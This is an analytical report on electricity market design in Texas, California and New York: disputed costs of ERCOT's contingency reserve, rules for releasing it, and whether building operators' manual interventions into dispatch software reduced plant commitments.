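ERCOT (2024) called claims that customers had paid an extra $8 billion to $12 billion "absolutely false". Most retailers buy power in advance, so they do not pay the real-time price for all the energy their customers use. ERCOT put the cost of buying the reserve in 2023 at $669 million.

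ERCOT is right that buyers were not billed the full $8 billion. That figure applies the real-time price to all energy, but only 17% of demand was exposed to that price on average in 2024. If the share was the same in summer 2023, buyers would have paid about $1.4 billion of the increase directly. The actual amount could be lower if retailers had bought more energy in advance for hot afternoons.

The estimate could also be too low. Potomac Economics points out that buying ahead offers little protection when high prices last, because sellers expect them and charge more in the next contract. The $669 million ERCOT paid for the reserve does not resolve this criticism, because the dispute is mainly about how the reserve affected the price of everything else.

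The average price from June to November rose by about 11% between 2022 and 2023, and ERCOT also attributed much of the increase to heat and growing demand. Demand passed 80,000 MW 49 times in summer 2023, compared with once the previous summer. But the average price of natural gas fell from $5.84 per million British thermal units in 2022 to $2.22 in 2023. Cheaper gas would normally lower electricity prices, so other factors probably pushed them up by more than 11%.

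The consultancy Aurora Energy Research reached a conclusion closer to ERCOT's. Its *ECRS analysis of 2023 ERCOT market price impacts* examined ten expensive days on which energy cost an estimated $10.6 billion, and attributed the high prices mainly to heat and plant breakdowns. It calculated that the cost would have been $8.3 billion lower if demand had matched ERCOT's peak forecast.

Both simulations could be right. In the example with 540 MW of demand, either cutting demand by 40 MW or releasing 40 MW of reserve would end the calculated shortage. Each change alone removes nearly the whole price increase, so an analyst who tests one at a time can attribute the full cost to the heat or to the reserve. The reserve policy may have contributed to the high prices even if the heat was necessary for them. ERCOT had no control over the heat but could have released more capacity.

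RTO Insider's *ERCOT Board, IMM Debate Ancillary Service Costs* reported that Bivens defended the estimate of at least $8 billion before ERCOT's board. Electricity prices, excluding adders, fell by 52% in 2024, while gas prices fell by only 14%. Potomac Economics attributes more than three-quarters of the drop in electricity prices to fewer artificial shortages. But those shortages became rarer largely because the weather was milder and supply had grown, so the drop does not isolate the policy's effect or settle the argument.

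### The rule for releasing the reserve

In March 2024, ERCOT proposed letting operators release the reserve to the dispatch software once the software had been at least 40 MW short of meeting demand for ten minutes in a row. Owners of the reserve capacity would have to offer the released energy at $750 per megawatt-hour or more. In the final version, operators would release 500 MW at a time.

The price floor was a compromise between generators, who had asked for $1,000, and consumer groups, who had asked for $100, according to ERCOT's comments in New Project Media's *ERCOT responds to IMM criticisms of its handling of ancillary services*. In the three-plant example, releasing B's reserve with this floor would lower the price from $5,000 to $750, although B's energy costs $40.

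The monitor saw no reasonable basis for the floor. McDonald (2024), in *NPRR Comments*, asked ERCOT to remove it. The monitor also objected to the trigger, because the software would have to calculate a false shortage for ten minutes before operators could end it.

ERCOT's board recommended the proposal on 18 June, but the Public Utility Commission of Texas rejected it on 25 July, as ERCOT's *ECRS Manual Deployment Triggers* (2024) records. ERCOT then had its operators follow the proposal's release trigger, but without the $750 floor that would have kept prices high. The procedure mattered less after December 2025, when ERCOT's software began allocating capacity between energy and reserves every five minutes.

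### The value of an avoided blackout

These costs alone are not enough to judge whether an intervention was worthwhile, because the main benefit is avoiding a possible blackout. In the three-plant market, suppose customers would pay $5,000 to avoid losing a megawatt-hour. If demand reaches 650 MW, starting C saves them $250,000 and adds $7,000 to production costs. If demand is only 500 MW, starting C adds $5,000 to production costs without preventing any loss.

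An operator who has to decide in advance should start C if the chance of the higher demand is more than about 2%:

0.02 × $250,000 = $5,000

At that level of risk, C would turn out to be unneeded on 49 days out of 50, and the operator would still have been right to start it each time. If customers valued a megawatt-hour at $20,000, the break-even chance of needing C would be about 0.5%, or one day in 200. A long record of unneeded starts is therefore weak evidence that operators are too cautious.

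The same calculation can show that an operator was too cautious. If the chance of the higher demand is one in 1,000, starting C avoids an expected loss of $250 and costs about $5,000. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs a good estimate of the risk at the time of the decision, and blackouts are too rare to estimate it directly from how often they occur.

Potomac Economics estimated the risk of buying less contingency reserve by combining historical rates of plant breakdowns and forecast errors with actual grid conditions from June 2023 to December 2024. It found that ERCOT could have bought half as much of the reserve and kept the yearly chance of a blackout between 5% and 10%. This supports Potomac's view that ERCOT bought too much, but the period contained no storm like the one in February 2021. A yearly probability also doesn't show how many people would lose power or for how long.

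ERCOT's evidence is a count of how often it used the reserve. Operators released it 52 times between June 2023 and May 2024.

| Reason for release | Times |
|---|---|
| Restoring frequency after a large unit failed | 16 |
| Covering a forecast rise in demand net of wind and solar | 19 |
| Adding supply at sunset on days of high demand and low wind | 10 |
| Relieving overloaded lines in South Texas | 7 |

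These releases show that the reserve was useful, but not that 52 blackouts would have happened without it. Operators might have used other reserves or called on customers who are paid to cut demand. Holding the capacity back may even have created some of the need, since the software could otherwise have used it earlier.

ERCOT paid $669 million for the reserve in 2023. In August 2024, the Texas commission adopted a value of $35,000 for each megawatt-hour of blackout avoided, for use in its reliability standard. At that value, the reserve would have to prevent about 19,000 megawatt-hours of blackouts to be worth its purchase price to customers, equivalent to cutting off 5,000 MW for just under four hours. One severe storm could cause a loss that large, but whether the reserve would prevent it depends on what fails, since reserve on a gas plant is little use if the plant freezes along with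 the rest.

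## What happened when manual practices were built into the software

ERCOT's operators no longer have to release contingency reserve by hand before the dispatch software can use it. Since 5 December 2025, the software has chosen energy and reserves together every five minutes, a method called real-time co-optimisation. ERCOT (2026) listed fewer manual actions and commitments by operators among its aims for the change, and expected the wholesale market to save more than $1 billion a year.

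Operators often intervene because the software lacks something the grid needs, so adding it to the software should reduce interventions. The simplest test is to compare the months before and after the change, but weather, demand and line outages also vary, and any of them can hide the effect or be mistaken for it.

### How the software can avoid starting a plant

Before the change, a plant that sold reserves a day ahead generally had to keep that capacity free, even if the grid later had a better use for it. Suppose the three-plant market joins a larger grid at plant A's end of the line. The line can carry 250 MW to the city, the city uses 540 MW, and the larger grid needs 50 MW of reserves from these plants.

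If B sold the reserves, it can produce only 250 MW. Plant A can send another 250 MW over the line. That leaves the city 40 MW short, so an operator starts plant C. A has 50 MW of spare capacity that the line cannot carry.

Software that chooses energy and reserves together can move the reserves to A. B then produces 290 MW and C stays off. This lowers the cost of production for the hour from $21,600 to $16,600.

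This works only if reserves at A are as useful as reserves at B. Reserves at A can help the larger grid, but if B fails, they can't reach the city over a full line, so an operator worried about losing B still has a reason to start C.

ERCOT also buys non-spinning reserve, a slower type that can come from plants that are off but start quickly. If C qualifies, it can hold the 50 MW without running, which lets B produce more energy.

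The new battery model gives the software another option by treating each battery as a single device that can move smoothly between charging and discharging. ERCOT used to represent each battery as two devices, one that produced power and one that consumed it. If a battery in the city is charging at 20 MW, switching it to discharging at 20 MW closes the 40 MW gap.

ERCOT changed its commitment software as well as its five-minute dispatch. In January 2026, Skiles and Long listed four factors that might explain why commitments had fallen since the launch:

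- The commitment software can relieve congestion by moving energy and reserves among plants, without starting another one.
- It can make full use of plants that are able to provide non-spinning reserve while off.
- It can trade energy against reserves.
- Owners' plans had become more accurate about how much charge their batteries would hold.

They did not estimate how much each factor contributed. The fourth looks doubtful as a lasting cause because owners' battery plans were still far off in May 2026.

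### Texas commitments from June 2025 to July 2026

ERCOT reports commitments in effective resource-hours, which leave out the time a plant spends starting up, shutting down or otherwise unavailable for dispatch. The table shows the monthly totals, rounded to the nearest hour, and the reasons ERCOT gave.

| Month | Total | For congestion | For capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 402 | 402 | 0 |
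| July 2025 | 227 | 227 | 0 |
| August 2025 | 416 | 416 | 0 |
| September 2025 | 788 | 767 | 22 |
| October 2025 | 426 | 279 | 147 |
| November 2025 | 390 | 390 | 0 |
| December 2025 (change on the 5th) | 130 | 107 | 23 |
| January 2026 | 340 | 286 | 55 |
| February 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| March 2026 | 328 | 99 | 229 |
| April 2026 | 51 | 34 | 17 |
| May 2026 | 387 | 84 | 303 |
| June 2026 | 436 | 146 | 290 |
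| July 2026 | 422 | 47 | 375 |

The average fell from about 442 hours a month between June and November 2025 to about 281 between January and July 2026, a drop of 36%. But only the second period includes late winter and spring. The combined total for June and July, which fall in both periods, rose from 629 hours in 2025 to 858 in 2026, an increase of 36%.

April 2026 provides the best evidence that the change reduced commitments. Peak demand was almost 9,000 MW higher than in April 2025, and line outages helped push congestion rent (the flow on each full line multiplied by its congestion price) to its highest level since February 2025. ERCOT (2026) still reported fewer commitments than in April 2024 or April 2025.

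Commitments also fell by two-thirds from November to December, although ERCOT (2026) reported the highest congestion rent since April 2025. This is slightly weaker evidence, because starting fewer plants to relieve full lines can raise congestion rent. February's zero commitments are weaker evidence still. Congestion rent was much lower that month than in March (ERCOT, 2026), so operators may have had little reason to start plants under either version of the software.

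In January, operators started many plants themselves. ERCOT (2026) attributes 233 of the month's 340 hours to manual actions on congestion during Winter Storm Fern. Most were for a South Texas limit that operators had also logged repeatedly in 2025. On 25 January, ERCOT declared an emergency after losing generation and having transmission line problems around San Antonio and Houston. The new software could move reserves between plants, but operators still wanted more plants running when equipment was failing.

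### Less congestion, more capacity

The reasons for the commitments changed more than the total. From June and July 2025 to the same months of 2026, hours logged for congestion fell by 69%, from 629 to 193, while hours logged for capacity rose from zero to 666.

This is roughly what one would expect from the change. Moving reserves from B to A helps when the grid has spare capacity in the wrong place. If demand is so high that the grid needs every running plant for energy or reserves, there is nothing left to swap, and only another plant, a battery or lower demand will help.

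The labels are too unreliable to settle this, though. In its reports for several months of 2025, including September and November, ERCOT described commitments as "nominally" for congestion. As Skiles found, most of the 2025 commitments with that label also covered an hour of forecast shortage. Operators may have started some plants for the same mix of reasons in both summers but logged them differently. ERCOT was also looking for better ways to classify commitments, so part of the shift could come from the classification.

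Relabelling cannot explain the higher total, and higher demand is a more likely cause. According to ERCOT (2026), demand reached a record 91,134 MW on 22 July 2026, 9,400 MW above the previous July's peak. Generation over the whole month rose by only 7.7% while commitments rose by 86%, but commitments depend mostly on a few difficult evenings. If the three-plant market has 600 MW running, a 5% rise in peak demand, from 590 to 620 MW, is enough to cause a shortage.

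A few plants can also change the monthly total. In July, five of the 22 plants that operators committed accounted for 64% of the hours, all logged for capacity.

ERCOT (2026) attributed the May total to days when plant outages and weak midday wind coincided with higher evening net load. False shortages caused by battery plans may also have added to it. Better data would reduce these false shortages more than another change to the optimisation would.

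The hot weather continued after July. The American Public Power Association (2026) reported that hourly demand averaged a record 74.5 GW in the week ending 22 August, 10% more than in the busiest week of summer 2025. Comparing the two Augusts would therefore have the same problem as the July comparison.

ERCOT also changed its pricing on 5 December. It replaced the separate price adder for reserve shortages with demand curves for each type of reserve, which changed what owners could earn by starting plants without an order. If more owners now do so, commitments will fall for a reason that has little to do with how the software handles congestion.

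To isolate the effect of co-optimisation, an analyst would have to run the same hours through the old and new software with identical inputs. The monthly totals alone suggest that the change reduced commitments for congestion, most clearly in April, but did not prevent a high level of commitments in a record summer. They don't show how many more plants operators would have started that summer with the old software.

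### Imbalance reserves in California

In May 2026, California introduced its extended day-ahead market, which other western areas can join, and a new product called imbalance reserves. The ISO buys upward reserves a day ahead in case real-time net load is higher than the day-ahead schedule, and downward reserves in case it is lower. A plant or battery that sells these reserves has to offer that flexibility to the real-time market.

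Suppose the day-ahead schedule in the three-plant market meets demand of 500 MW, and the ISO wants to be ready for another 120 MW. A and B together have 100 MW to spare, so the software looks for the last 20 MW from C or another source. If that would cost more than the ISO is willing to pay, the software buys less than the full 120 MW.

Operators used to choose how much to add for uncertainty after the day-ahead market had set energy prices. The market now buys imbalance reserves at the same time as energy, so the cost of the reserves can affect day-ahead prices, and it pays sellers for being available.

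Operators were already making few additions before the product arrived, so a fall after May 2026 would be poor evidence that the product works. CAISO described day-ahead adjustments as minimal between October 2025 and January 2026, and reported that operators later used them mainly during a heat wave in mid-March.

Operators still made additions on two days in June, on top of the imbalance reserves. As before, they seem to make additions on a few unusual days. This suggests that the product has not removed their reasons for concern on such days, but two days in June are weak evidence of how it will perform over a year.

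Exceptional dispatch also rose in May, the first month of imbalance reserves. The rise is weak evidence against the reserves, because much exceptional dispatch comes from line outages and tests, which they are not meant to address. The wider market started in the same month and can change imports, exports and the plants available to the software, which makes any comparison even harder.

### Requirements that may be too high

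California's market monitor has warned that the imbalance reserve requirement may be too high in most hours. The ISO designed the upward requirement to cover the 97.5th percentile of the estimated error, so net load should exceed the covered range only about one time in 40. In 2025, operators rarely chose that percentile for their own additions, and on about half of days they added nothing.

Imbalance reserves could therefore add more spare capacity on an ordinary day than operators used to add manually. If operators would have added nothing on a mild Tuesday and the software buys 1,500 MW of reserves, the record shows no operator intervention, but buyers still pay for the reserves and the software may start plants to provide them.

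The two amounts are not fully equivalent. Operators' additions affected a later step that mostly kept capacity available, whereas imbalance reserves also replace some of the flexibility that the market used to get without a separate payment. A high requirement may also cost little on days when batteries have plenty of spare capacity. To tell whether the requirement is too high, the ISO would have to compare the cost of the last few hundred megawatts with the shortages they prevent.

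The ISO's experience with the flexible ramping product shows how hard it is to calculate such a requirement. This product keeps capacity ready in the real-time market for changes in net load that the forecast misses. The ISO estimates the possible error with a regression, a statistical method that relates past errors to forecast conditions. In simplified form:

possible error = *a* + *b* × forecast solar output

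If *a* is 400 MW and *b* is 0.1, the requirement is 400 MW at night and 900 MW when forecast solar output is 5,000 MW. The monitor found that the regression's coefficients, such as *b*, were statistically significant in only 31% of intervals. In the rest, the coefficient could not be distinguished from zero, so the extra 500 MW might be mostly noise.

This result is a reason to doubt that the requirement rises and falls at the right times, which is the main advantage of a regression over using the same margin every day. It does not show that the requirement is too high or too low on average. A real relationship can also fail the test if the sample is too small.

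Staff also have to decide which past errors to include in the calculation. CAISO's forecasting staff have described how they identify anomalous data for both products before setting the ranges of values to discard. These choices could matter a good deal at the 97.5th percentile, where the model behind the earlier uncertainty addition had only a handful of observations for each hour. Discarding a few extreme errors improves the estimate if they came from faulty data, but if they came from a real storm, the requirement will be too low for the next one.

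### The Greenwood constraint in New York

New York made a much narrower change in April 2025, when NYISO added the Greenwood breaker arrangement to its market models. Operators had previously run plants outside the market to meet the need associated with that arrangement. After the change, the software could choose plants to meet the need and include it in local prices.

Days with commitments for local reserves in New York City then fell by 40% from the second quarter to the third.

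The new constraint probably accounts for only a small part of the drop, since the monitor attributes the drop to new transmission. The counts also cover the whole city, and there were slightly fewer such days in the first quarter, before NYISO changed the model, than in the third. A count for Greenwood alone, with the same lines out of service before and after the change, would be a much better test.

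### Whether judgement moves to the people who set requirements

One objection to all these changes is that they only move discretion from the control room to the staff who set the software's requirements. This objection applies more to deciding how much reserve to hold than to deciding which plant should hold it.

When ERCOT's software moves 50 MW of reserves from B to A, it solves a problem that people could not solve well by hand every five minutes, and it does not shift the decision to someone else. Great Britain's Open Balancing Platform also saves work without shifting it to others, by letting operators send hundreds of small instructions at once. The Greenwood constraint describes how a breaker connects a few circuits, so it requires little judgment once engineers have decided which failures the grid must withstand.

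Software cannot settle the amount of reserve in the same way, because it depends on how much people will pay to reduce the risk of a blackout. Texas now builds part of that judgement into its demand curves, which set how much the software will pay for each additional megawatt of reserve. Suppose the grid needs 50 MW of non-spinning reserve, but the curve still values the 60th megawatt at $10. If exactly 60 MW is available, the price can be $10 even though the grid has more than it needs.

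In February 2026, two months after the launch, ERCOT's market monitor, Potomac Economics, told ERCOT's board that the real-time market was buying surplus non-spinning reserve at a shortage price, often above the prices of other reserves. The monitor recommended ending the curve at the planned quantity and then redrawing it.

Non-spinning reserve still cost more than the faster contingency reserve in June, averaging $1.98 in the real-time market compared with $0.55 (ERCOT, 2026). The curve may not be the only cause. Batteries can supply fast reserves cheaply, but rules on how long they must sustain their output, which people also set, can limit how much non-spinning reserve they sell.

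ERCOT's staff also still set minimum quantities. Effective 1 September 2026, ERCOT raised the minimum for non-spinning reserve in a limited number of hours, mainly overnight (ERCOT, 2026). In those hours, the two slower reserves must total at least as much as the two faster ones. If the faster ones total 2,500 MW and the slower ones 2,200 MW, ERCOT must add 300 MW of non-spinning reserve. This requirement does not appear in the commitment data, although an operator's decision to start a plant every night for the same reason would.

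California fits the objection best. The California ISO's staff chose the percentile, the statistical model and the treatment of unusual data for imbalance reserves, and operators can still add to the result afterwards. But moving judgement into a calculation doesn't always make a market more cautious. After the ISO changed how it estimated uncertainty in December 2023, it procured much less capacity through residual unit commitment.

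A requirement is easier to challenge than an operator's decision. ERCOT described its September increase in a filing and posted the quantities for each hour before they took effect. Potomac Economics could object to the demand curve because anyone could compare its prices with the amount of reserve available. To challenge an operator's decision to start plant C at 16:00, an outsider has to reconstruct what the operator knew at the time, after the plant has already run.

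However, a mistake in a requirement can do more damage, because the software repeats it in every hour the requirement applies. It can also take much longer to correct. An operator can stop adding 150 MW to the demand figure as soon as the weather improves, but ERCOT left a known flaw in its reliability price adder uncorrected for years.
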